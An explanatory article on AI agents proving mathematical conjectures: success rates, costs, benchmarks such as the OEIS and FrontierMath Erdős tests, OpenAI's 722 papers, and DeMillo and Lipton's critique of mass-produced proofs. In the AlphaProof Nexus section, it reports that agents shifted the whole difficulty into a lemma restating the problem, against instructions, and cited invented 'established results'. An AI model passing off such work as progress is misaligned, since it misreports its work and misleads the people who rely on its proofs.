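Genbox was first by total proofs but is last here, so a count of solved problems is weak evidence of which model is better at solving them. Genbox's last place also doesn't show that Claude was worse, because Genbox may have chosen harder problems or had many agents that were still working.

The names of the models are a smaller problem. Left to Solve doesn't run the models, so it probably relies on users or their agents to report which one they used. The leaderboard had "gemini-4-carbon" in one entry and "Gemini 4 Neon (XHigh)" in another, which suggests that people or agents filled in the names themselves. Only the second entry includes an effort setting, which can affect how long a model works on a problem and how much it costs. A fair comparison would give every model the same problems,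 tools and budget.

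## How often AI agents prove such conjectures in controlled tests

On launch day, the checker on Left to Solve had accepted about 32 proofs for every 100 problems that agents had taken. This is not a success rate, because most of the proofs were of known results and many agents were still working. Users also chose their own problems, models and budgets.

An agent's success rate can depend heavily on which problems it tries. Suppose an agent can solve 60 of the 100 easy problems in a catalogue and 9 of the 900 hard ones. If it tries them all, it solves about 7%. If its owner picks only the easy ones, it solves 60%. The site doesn't publish the data needed to correct for this effect.

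News of AI solutions elsewhere has the same weakness. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". He added that companies often leave out the cost, that human experts may have helped, and that part of a solution may already have been in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, found at least 57 entries for contributions by AI alone up to 30 June on a public wiki about the Erdős problems. Nobody can calculate a success rate from this count without knowing which problems people tried and how much they spent.

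In a controlled test, researchers choose the problems before the agents start, give each attempt the same budget, and report the result for every problem. The graveyard on Left to Solve records failures, but an agent would add one failure whether it gave up after ten minutes or worked for three days.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind ran the first large test of this kind on open problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues built AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro write Lean proofs. The basic agent starts from a file with the statement and a `sorry`, and then works in a loop:

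1. The model writes part of a proof, often with new lemmas that have a `sorry` of their own.
2. Lean compiles the file, and the model uses any error message to correct it.
3. If a `sorry` remains at the end of the session, the model adds a comment on what it has learned.
4. A new session starts from that file.

The full version adds AlphaProof, a specialised Lean prover for olympiad-level problems, which tries to fill individual gaps. It may find a proof, or a disproof that shows the agent has to change the lemma. The full version also keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs. Lean doesn't score unfinished proofs, so a cheaper model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the agents build more often on those with high ratings.

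Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on all 353 open Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, with a limit of 3,000 sessions for each. It solved nine, or 2.5%, and experts confirmed that all nine Lean statements were faithful. One was from Erdős Problem 125, which concerns the sums of two whole numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question was whether, once N is large, these sums always make up at least some fixed share, above zero, of the numbers up to N. The agent proved that they don't, because the share falls below any such level for some very large N.

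The nine statements come from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of these as unambiguously resolved. For Problem 138, for example, the agent proved only a variant.

Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS. They had Gemini pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automatic proving, but eight later dropped out for technical reasons. The full agent proved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%. A manual review found that all 44 had correct statements and no earlier proof.

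Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the cost of the agent's failed attempts on 344 other statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems was expensive.

They also read the best unfinished proofs from a sample of the failures. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the problem in different words, even when told not to. Other drafts relied on "established results" that the model had made up. On Left to Solve, an agent that restated problems in this way would split them into parts without making them easier.

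The basic agent later solved all nine Erdős statements too, with 100 attempts at each. It was cheaper than the full agent on most of the problems in the published comparison, but cost two to five times as much on Problems 125 and 138. The comparison included only problems that the full agent had already solved, so it left out any that only the basic agent would have solved.

*h1* (2026) describes a newer prover that solved six of these Erdős statements in 69% of single attempts on average, close to the full agent's 72%. The same selection explains these high scores. All six were already known to be within reach, so neither figure measures the chance of solving a new open problem.

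### The same conjectures with a simpler agent

In August, Adamczewski tested ordinary language models on the 492 OEIS conjectures. Each model ran as an agent with only a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed its remaining time and budget. It could run Lean and some standard mathematical software, but had no internet access. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a limit of $50 and 72 hours.

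| System | Share of the 492 settled | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% | Roughly $10 |

The simple agent with Claude Opus 4.8 solved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus. Better models probably explain much of the difference, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

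Adamczewski then raised the limit to $200 for a random sample of 100 conjectures. Claude Fable 5 solved 44%, GPT-5.6 Sol 43% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 29%. With only 100 conjectures, the one-point gap between the first two is too small to show which is better.

Giving the agent 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023 made no difference, and neither did giving it helper agents, a permanent memory and a to-do list. The papers may have helped little because few people had written about these conjectures, but that is a guess.

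Some of the solved conjectures required substantial mathematics to prove. One concerns A048153, a sequence whose nth term is the sum of the remainders when the squares 1², 2², …, n² are each divided by n. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. The conjecture was that the sum is never more than (n² − 1)/2, which is 12 for n = 5. The proof cost $86 and used advanced tools from number theory, including Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-functions.

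Others needed a long search. A232616 counts how many of the numbers 2¹ − 1, 2² − 2, 2³ − 3 and so on must be taken, in order, for their remainders on division by n to include every possible value. The conjecture was that this count is always less than 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime. An agent found that it fails for n = 550,172, where the count is at least 17,135,927 and 2(p − 1) is at most 17,135,926. This disproof cost $56.

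The true success rates may be slightly lower than reported. Adamczewski didn't recheck the Lean statements and thought some were probably wrong, and wrong statements tend to be easier to settle.

### What a solved conjecture costs

The $10 average for Claude Opus 4.8 covers only the attempts that worked. Somebody who wants solved conjectures has to pay for the failures too. The model settled 147 conjectures and failed on the other 345. If each failure used its full $50, the bill was

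147 × $10 + 345 × $50 = $1,470 + $17,250 = $18,720,

and dividing by 147 gives about $127 per solved conjecture.

This is an upper estimate, because some agents may have stopped before reaching the spending limit. The true figure is probably not much lower, since Adamczewski reports that the limit ended most unsuccessful attempts.

The same calculation gives about $148 for GPT-5.5 and $186 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 had the cheapest successes, but it would have cost more overall than Claude Opus 4.8 because it failed more often.

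A lower spending limit makes each solution much cheaper. Adamczewski found that each tenfold increase in spending raises the share of conjectures solved by roughly ten percentage points. If agents solve 30% at $50 per attempt, they should solve about 20% at $5. A hundred attempts at $5 would then cost at most $500 and solve about 20 conjectures, or at most about $25 each. These estimates are rough, partly because agents know their budget and may pace themselves.

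Adamczewski expects the best models in the test to settle about 216 of the 492 conjectures at $200 per attempt. That is only 69 more than at $50, but the 276 failures alone could cost $55,200, nearly three times the total cost at $50. An agent's owner who wants as many solutions as possible should therefore try many conjectures briefly before spending much on any one.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Unlike the OEIS test, which deliberately left out famous problems, FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from September, uses conjectures chosen for their apparent difficulty and interest. Bloom selected 68 from the open Erdős problems, and each had to be hard enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and the agent had the collection of papers and the extra tools from the start.

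Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. At $300 per attempt, 68 attempts cost up to $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. That is roughly 80 times the upper estimate for an OEIS conjecture.

GPT-6 Astra also disproved Erdős Problem 1 during this run, but the disproof didn't count. The testers didn't yet know the model's price and had set its budget nearly twice as high as they intended. When they recalculated the costs, they found that the disproof had cost $405.

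The problem dates from 1931 and is about sets of positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets or a different agent setup. In total, the model solved five conjectures at a cost of over $220,000, or more than $44,000 each.

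| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The agent also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. GPT-6 Astra could solve two of the hard Erdős problems every time and three some of the time, and the rest were probably much harder for it, so it doesn't have a 3% chance on each one. Paying for another attempt helps with a problem like 548, but may waste money on most of the list.

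Epoch AI has since kept a list of everyone's solutions to the benchmark's problems, with or without AI. By about the end of October the list had 17 solutions, far more than the two from the original run, but these solutions had no common budget or count of attempts. Still, many of the problems could be solved within months, so the 3% quickly became outdated as a guide to what people and AI systems could achieve.

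### Newer tests of the models on the site

The models on the site's launch-day leaderboard, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, are all newer than those in the OEIS test, so agents on the site may well do better than 30% on similar conjectures.

The most useful newer result for GPT-6 Astra comes from First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics. In October, it gave five systems ten problems. The organisers knew that each problem had a solution of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and 30 experts graded their written proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that coordinates work by the same model, solved nine for $1,888. A system using the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none, so users who bring a free model to Left to Solve may get much worse results.

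GPT-6 Astra scored 70% on one set of research problems and 3% on another within about a month. One reason is that every First Proof problem had a short solution, while nobody knew whether the Erdős problems had one. Another is that First Proof accepted ordinary written proofs, while FrontierMath Erdős required Lean. A model can find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument uses standard theorems that Mathlib lacks.

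*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested this second difficulty separately. It gave agents 341 theorems from advanced mathematics with their written proofs, so the agents only had to produce the Lean version. Even with budgets of up to $200 per theorem, success depended mainly on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas, and less on the branch of mathematics. OEIS conjectures usually need little of this material, which is one reason they suit Lean agents well.

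### What the rates imply for Left to Solve

Agents could plausibly have found thousands of genuine solutions to OEIS conjectures. At a 30% success rate, they would have to try about 10,300 conjectures to solve the 3,093 open problems that 林 reported for 8 December, and at 44% about 7,000. Left to Solve had 55,471 open problems in prose at launch, so it could have had enough suitable ones, although its home page doesn't show how many came from the OEIS.

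The cost is plausible too. At $127 each, 3,093 solutions would cost about $390,000. With a $5 limit per attempt, they would cost at most about $77,000, shared among everyone who took part. Many users had subscriptions, so they may have paid much less than these pay-as-you-go prices.

A bigger doubt is whether the OEIS has enough open conjectures. DeepMind started with 2,649, and agents with a 44% success rate would solve only about 1,170 of them. If most of the site's solutions come from the OEIS, the site must list several times as many OEIS conjectures as DeepMind did, or its agents must succeed far more often. Both are possible, because DeepMind's collection may have missed some conjectures, and Gemini left out the trivial ones, which Left to Solve had no obvious reason to exclude.

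A list with many faulty statements would also produce a high success rate. The controlled tests make the site's total believable, but they can't confirm it. They give much less support to the idea that agents have solved 40% of the whole catalogue, the share of entries with an accepted proof. The best result on selected OEIS conjectures was 44%, with $200 for each attempt, and the catalogue also includes many problems that specialists have worked on for decades.

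These rates don't apply to problems such as P versus NP. A typical OEIS conjecture may be open because few people have tried it, so a standard method or a long computer search can be enough to settle it. Specialists have already tried the standard methods on famous problems, and a computer search can't prove most true general statements. Proofs of famous problems may also need theory that nobody has yet written in Lean. Spending more doesn't necessarily overcome these obstacles, as the 172 failed attempts on Erdős problems suggest.

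AI systems have nevertheless solved some famous problems. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Erdős Problem 90, the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the most impressive results before the benchmark's release had come from inside AI companies, which had disclosed little about their experiments. Without knowing how many attempts failed or how much the companies spent, a user of Left to Solve can infer almost nothing from such a success about the chances of solving another famous problem with an ordinary subscription.

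## How much the solved problems matter to mathematics

The proof of the A167481 conjecture settled a question that had been open for fifteen years, but it made almost no difference to mathematics. Anyone could already compute the terms from the definition, and the known terms already fitted the recurrence. Probably very few mathematicians will ever need the theorem.

Mathematicians usually also want a proof to explain why a statement is true. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, quote the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that "a good proof makes us wiser". Their example is the prime number theorem, which had been proved half a century before Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found a more elementary proof. Nobody doubted the theorem by then, so the new proof was valuable for its ideas.

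A proof can also contain a method that works on other problems. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a trick for replacing a manifold (a space that may be curved) with an object from another branch of mathematics, which he used in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer says he found the same trick in two AI solutions that OpenAI published in October, and that the problems they solve "could not be farther apart".

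Some results matter because they connect two questions. Suppose an agent showed that an obscure conjecture about a sequence implies the Collatz conjecture. According to Adamczewski, mathematicians would often treat this as the definitive word on the obscure conjecture, because proving it would be at least as hard as proving Collatz. But a count of solved problems would leave this result out, because the agent would have neither proved nor disproved any problem on the list.

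### How much attention the OEIS conjectures had received

Most of the solved problems on Left to Solve reportedly came from the OEIS. The site's home page has no data on how much work people had already done on these problems, but Adamczewski collected such data for the 492 OEIS conjectures in the benchmark. For about 231 of them (47%), the sequence's entry listed no links or references.

The conjectures came from 127 people, but the number theorist Zhi-Wei Sun proposed about 182 of them, or 37%. The others proposed between two and three each on average. A language model matched the conjectures to their proposers, so a few names may be wrong.

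Nobody can work for long on each of 182 conjectures, but some of them can still be good. Every natural number is a sum of four squares, x² + y² + z² + w². Sun conjectured that one can always choose x, y, z and w so that x + 3y + 5z is a square too. For example, 7 = 1² + 1² + 1² + 2², and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Mathematicians took this conjecture seriously and eventually proved it.

Links and references are only a rough measure of attention. A paper about a sequence may not mention the conjecture, and failed attempts to prove it may go unpublished. Still, the figures support Adamczewski's view that most of these conjectures had received little attention.

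The conjectures on Left to Solve may be less interesting on average than those in the benchmark, because Google DeepMind filtered trivial conjectures out of the benchmark and nobody seems to have done the same for the site. The OEIS's volunteer editors reject contrived or uninteresting sequences, but an interesting sequence can still have a dull conjecture attached to it.

Easy conjectures may matter more to students than to specialists. The answers hardly matter to anyone else, but a student who proves an easy conjecture learns how to do research and gets a first result. If agents solve most of these conjectures, students will have fewer problems to start with.

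### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 had far fewer results than Left to Solve, but on much better-known problems. The company posted 722 papers by an internal model to GitHub. According to Leech and colleagues, these papers contain solutions to 90 of the 500 problems on ProofAtlas's list of the most important open problems.

One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver near the edge of the region where they might lie. The result implies that the number of primes up to x can differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). It also covers a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

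Leech and colleagues rate such results separately for significance, originality, follow-ups and practical use. They call this result's significance "unprecedented if true" but suggest that the methods may not be very original. They already knew of one follow-up paper, and four other papers in the release cited the result. In November, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded the result for the zeta function itself.

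The model needed little computing for most of the results. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average computing used was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

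News reports gave different totals for the release. Most of the differences are easy to explain:

| Figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | Papers released on 6 October |
| 719 | Papers left after OpenAI withdrew three |
| 372 | Problems, or groups of related results, that the papers address |
| "Nearly 400" | The same 372, rounded |
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
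| 300 | Main results with Lean code by 9 October |
| 162 | Problems with Lean code, out of 372 |

The figure of 162 is the least certain. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported on 8 October that Lean had verified 162 of the 722 manuscripts (22%). A day later, Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gave 300 out of 719 (42%). OpenAI had promised to add more Lean code, but probably didn't add that much overnight. If the 162 are problems rather than manuscripts, they make up 44% of the 372 problems, which is close to Signal Desk's 42%. DeMillo and Lipton also describe the 162 as papers, so their account probably understates how much of the release Lean had checked.

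TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 are about 9% of these. OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions, about 234, are therefore about 6% of the problems given to the model.

OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

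Many of the mathematicians who sent reactions to Proofs and Prompts were stunned. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, found that OpenAI's list included almost all the major open problems in that field. Some colleagues in other fields were insisting that the solved problems in their own fields weren't so important, but Wu had "already passed that stage". Because these mathematicians chose to respond, their reactions don't show what mathematicians in general thought.

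Henry Wilton, who had at least thirteen favourite problems on the list, was angry. He described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, which gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. OpenAI had used up hundreds of these problems at once, without naming authors or submitting the papers to journals. He also objected that the company hadn't disclosed its failure rate, which was only partly fair, because OpenAI published the approximate number of problems it tried.

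Wilton's main complaint applies less to Left to Solve. Mathematicians can organise the work of a whole field around a famous conjecture, but hardly any had planned their research around the recurrence for the integer sequence A167481.

### DeMillo's case against mass-produced proofs

Richard DeMillo has made the most detailed argument that results like those on Left to Solve have little value. His argument goes back to "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", a 1979 paper with Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis that criticised a movement to prove mathematically that computer programs work. The three computer scientists argued that people come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work.

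DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in November 2026, after OpenAI's release. Their argument has five steps:

1. A theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have examined and absorbed its proof.
2. People have a limited amount of attention for this work.
3. AI has made proofs almost free to produce, but understanding them and judging their value remains expensive.
4. Lean can't do this work for people. The Lean statement may be wrong, the checker may have bugs, and nobody learns anything from a proof they can't read.
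5. A flood of proofs therefore makes it harder to find the few that deserve attention.

The paper came out the day before Left to Solve opened. On 2 December, on Number 10, DeMillo described the site as "more empirical evidence" for this argument. He pointed to the site's backlog of unreviewed proofs and to news reports that repeated its count of solved problems.

The post shows that the site was producing proofs faster than people could assess them, but DeMillo gave no example of anyone who had wasted time on the site's proofs or missed a good result because of them.

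### Does a theorem need human readers?

The first step is partly a claim about what "proof" means. DeMillo and Lipton write that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". Someone can accept their definition and still find it useful to know that a statement is true. For example, a programmer who needs the terms of A167481 can safely use the recurrence without reading its 37-line Lean proof.

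They reply that a verified proof carries only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". But one bit can matter a lot. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". DeMillo and Lipton correctly point out that these theorems are valid whether or not the hypothesis is true, but anyone who wants to use them to establish their conclusions needs a proof of the hypothesis.

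Lean also makes the remaining human work easier. Wilton expected to need months to check and digest OpenAI's proofs. When a proof comes with Lean code that states the theorem faithfully, readers don't have to search the argument for mistakes and can spend their time on the ideas, though Lean doesn't help them decide whether those ideas are interesting.

AI proofs cost money, although DeMillo and Lipton put the cost of another logical argument at "exactly zero". In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) estimates that AI companies spent an average of about $110 to solve a problem and $940 to write the proof in Lean. Both numbers are very uncertain, but the difference suggests that checking a proof by machine can cost far more than finding it. Even so, the total of about $1,050 is very little compared with the cost of months of a specialist's time.

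DeMillo and Lipton's argument is stronger when applied to Lean statements. Their example is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, so V − E + F = 4. Euler proved the formula without a definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took about a hundred years to settle the definitions.

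AI-written definitions can have the same kind of flaw, but people can check them without reading the proof. For an OEIS conjecture, checking them usually takes a few minutes.

DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, because mathematicians keep refining the definitions. The prediction was already wrong when they published it, because the formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis had come out five days earlier.

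DeMillo and Lipton's argument about bugs in the checker is partly right. Lean's home page promised that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", and the false proofs of the summer showed that it didn't. But they are wrong that a mathematician also has to trust the language model's reasoning, since the kernel checks the finished proof. They also say the independent kernel nanoda failed because it shared a blind spot with Lean, but the version that accepted the false Collatz proof had a separate bug.

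They also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of three papers as evidence that automated proof is fragile. None of those papers had Lean code, so the withdrawals are better evidence for checking papers in Lean than against it.

A more worrying possibility is a "Single Point of Collapse", in which a false lemma gets into a library that everyone uses. Agents could then prove anything from it, and thousands of later results might depend on the mistake. A smaller collapse happened when the sign error in OpenAI's papers brought down two dependent papers. Left to Solve is less exposed if most of its proofs build directly on Mathlib and not on each other, which seems likely for short OEIS proofs. Its split problems, however, depend on several agents' work.

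The last part of the argument is that people can't learn from a proof they can't read. This is a serious problem for huge Lean files. But Sauer recognised a familiar technique in OpenAI's written papers, so AI proofs can contain ideas that people understand. Many of the site's proofs may also be short enough to read. The A167481 proof takes half a page on paper, but it has no new idea to learn.

### Can other people reuse the lemmas?

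The proof of an unimportant theorem might still contain lemmas that help with other problems. The A167481 proof seems unlikely to, because one of the two facts it needs is about that sequence alone and the other was already in Mathlib.

Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, studied how reusable AI-written Lean code is in general. They compared four libraries written by AI with three written or reviewed by people, including Mathlib. Their counts included inline claims, which are facts proved inside a longer proof. For example, an agent proving that 6 divides n³ − n might show inside the proof that 3 divides it. Other proofs can't use that fact unless the agent turns it into a separate lemma.

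| | Human-written libraries | AI-written libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Median proof length, in tokens (symbols and words of code) | 10 to 17 | 22 to 49 |
| Definitions and theorems marked private, so other files can't use them | 1% to 4% | 14% to 37% |
| Share of the text in items used exactly once | 31% to 43% | 37% to 61% |

The AI-written code was less convenient to reuse on most of these measures. This may be partly because it was written to prove particular results, since Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, about as many as two of the AI libraries. But only about 3% of the archive's items are private, so that purpose doesn't explain why the AI-written code has a larger share of private items.

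Asher and Pellegrino didn't study Left to Solve. Agents on the site earn credit for proving a particular statement, so they have little reason to make their lemmas useful to others. The exception is a split problem, where agents have to write separate lemmas.

AI-written libraries can still be useful when someone builds them for reuse. Axiom reported in November that its prover had used the company's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups to formalise thirty published theorems. This shows that Axiom's own system can build on the library, but not whether other people find it convenient.

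### Sorting the results afterwards

DeMillo's argument about attention is weakest if mathematicians can leave most of the proofs unread in a database and look only at the ones that matter. Picking those out is fairly easy for famous problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, arranged 188 of OpenAI's papers by subject and marked which groups had Lean code. It used the repository as it stood one day after the release.

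Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematics papers mention them. By 2 December, 32 of the top 100 had been solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, had solved five of the top ten. So it would be wrong to dismiss AI mathematics in general as noise.

The same ranking would be almost useless for most OEIS conjectures. Papers rarely mention them in a title or abstract, so nearly all would tie at zero. That would separate them from the famous problems, but it wouldn't identify an obscure conjecture that will turn out to matter. The best evidence of that would be later use, such as a paper that needs the result, which could take years to appear.

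Sorting also works only if the records are accurate. A mathematician who looks up an old conjecture and finds a proof of the wrong statement loses time, and may drop a good problem thinking it has been solved. DeMillo and Lipton cite Terence Tao's related worry that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" mathematics by discouraging people from looking for more insightful proofs.

DeMillo and Lipton think whoever produces a result should have to show why it matters. As a test, they propose that an AI company choose one theorem and send someone to explain it and answer questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks.

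Giving a talk on a proof is a good test of whether anybody understands it. Most users of Left to Solve would fail, since they only had to paste a line. Requiring talks for thousands of OEIS conjectures would make little sense, because they would use up the attention that DeMillo and Lipton want to protect. But it would be reasonable to ask contributors for two sentences on why a result is interesting, and to let them leave the space blank if there is no reason.

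### Papers, letters and credit

The site's main attempt to make its results readable is its papers for humans. Its home page doesn't give the number of papers or the reviewers' names.

The site also has a page of letters to "the authors we build on". Writing to them is sensible and courteous, and they are often the best placed to notice that a statement is wrong or an answer is already known. For A167481, the obvious person to ask is R. J. Mathar, who proposed the recurrence. OpenAI is working on similar problems with more money. Its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced in September that independent mathematicians would advise the company on reviewing and communicating its results, and OpenAI has since promised to pay for workshops on understanding those results.

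Left to Solve is more open about credit than OpenAI, whose papers name no individual authors. But many contributors to the site appear only under a username, so they risk little if their result turns out to be worthless. DeMillo and Lipton argue that the risk of presenting a worthless result makes mathematicians careful about what they present.

Prove2Me, another website where AI agents work on mathematics, is organised differently. Its agents mostly write known results in Lean, and the person who proposes a project can explain why it matters before anyone starts. One project aims to prove in Lean a published theorem that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.3737 steps, compared with about n³ for the method taught in school. The project's description covers the theorem's place in the history of the problem, which parts of the code other projects could reuse, and the fact that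 the result is already known. Agents had completed 101 of the site's 128 projects.

TheoremDB is closer to Left to Solve, because its agents work on open problems. Each problem has a shared file with the partial results, the failed approaches and the code behind any computation. The site grades solutions by the evidence that they are correct, and a Lean proof gets the highest grade. A trivial theorem with a Lean proof would therefore rank above a deep one without it. One of the site's problems, whose answer has no obvious use, is to count the starting patterns that eventually fill an 8 × 8 board if an empty square fills whenever at least two of its neighbours are full.

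ProofAtlas records whether a proof has been checked separately from whether people have accepted it. For example, it listed a proof of Sendov's conjecture, a well-known question about polynomials, as checked in Lean with the "acceptance review" still open. Left to Solve could use a similar label for its thousands of accepted proofs that nobody has reviewed.

Neither the editors of the OEIS nor Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems site, seems to have commented publicly on the proofs from Left to Solve. FrontierMath Erdős gives some idea of Bloom's priorities, since he and Adamczewski used only about one in ten of the open problems for it. But they may have left out some problems because they looked too easy, not because they were dull.

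Some entries in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) already have notes about AI proofs, including results from Google DeepMind's system. A note like this is probably the most useful place for a small theorem, because people who look up the sequence will see it and nobody else has to. But volunteers have to approve additions, and spending ten minutes on each of 3,000 new proofs would take them 500 hours.
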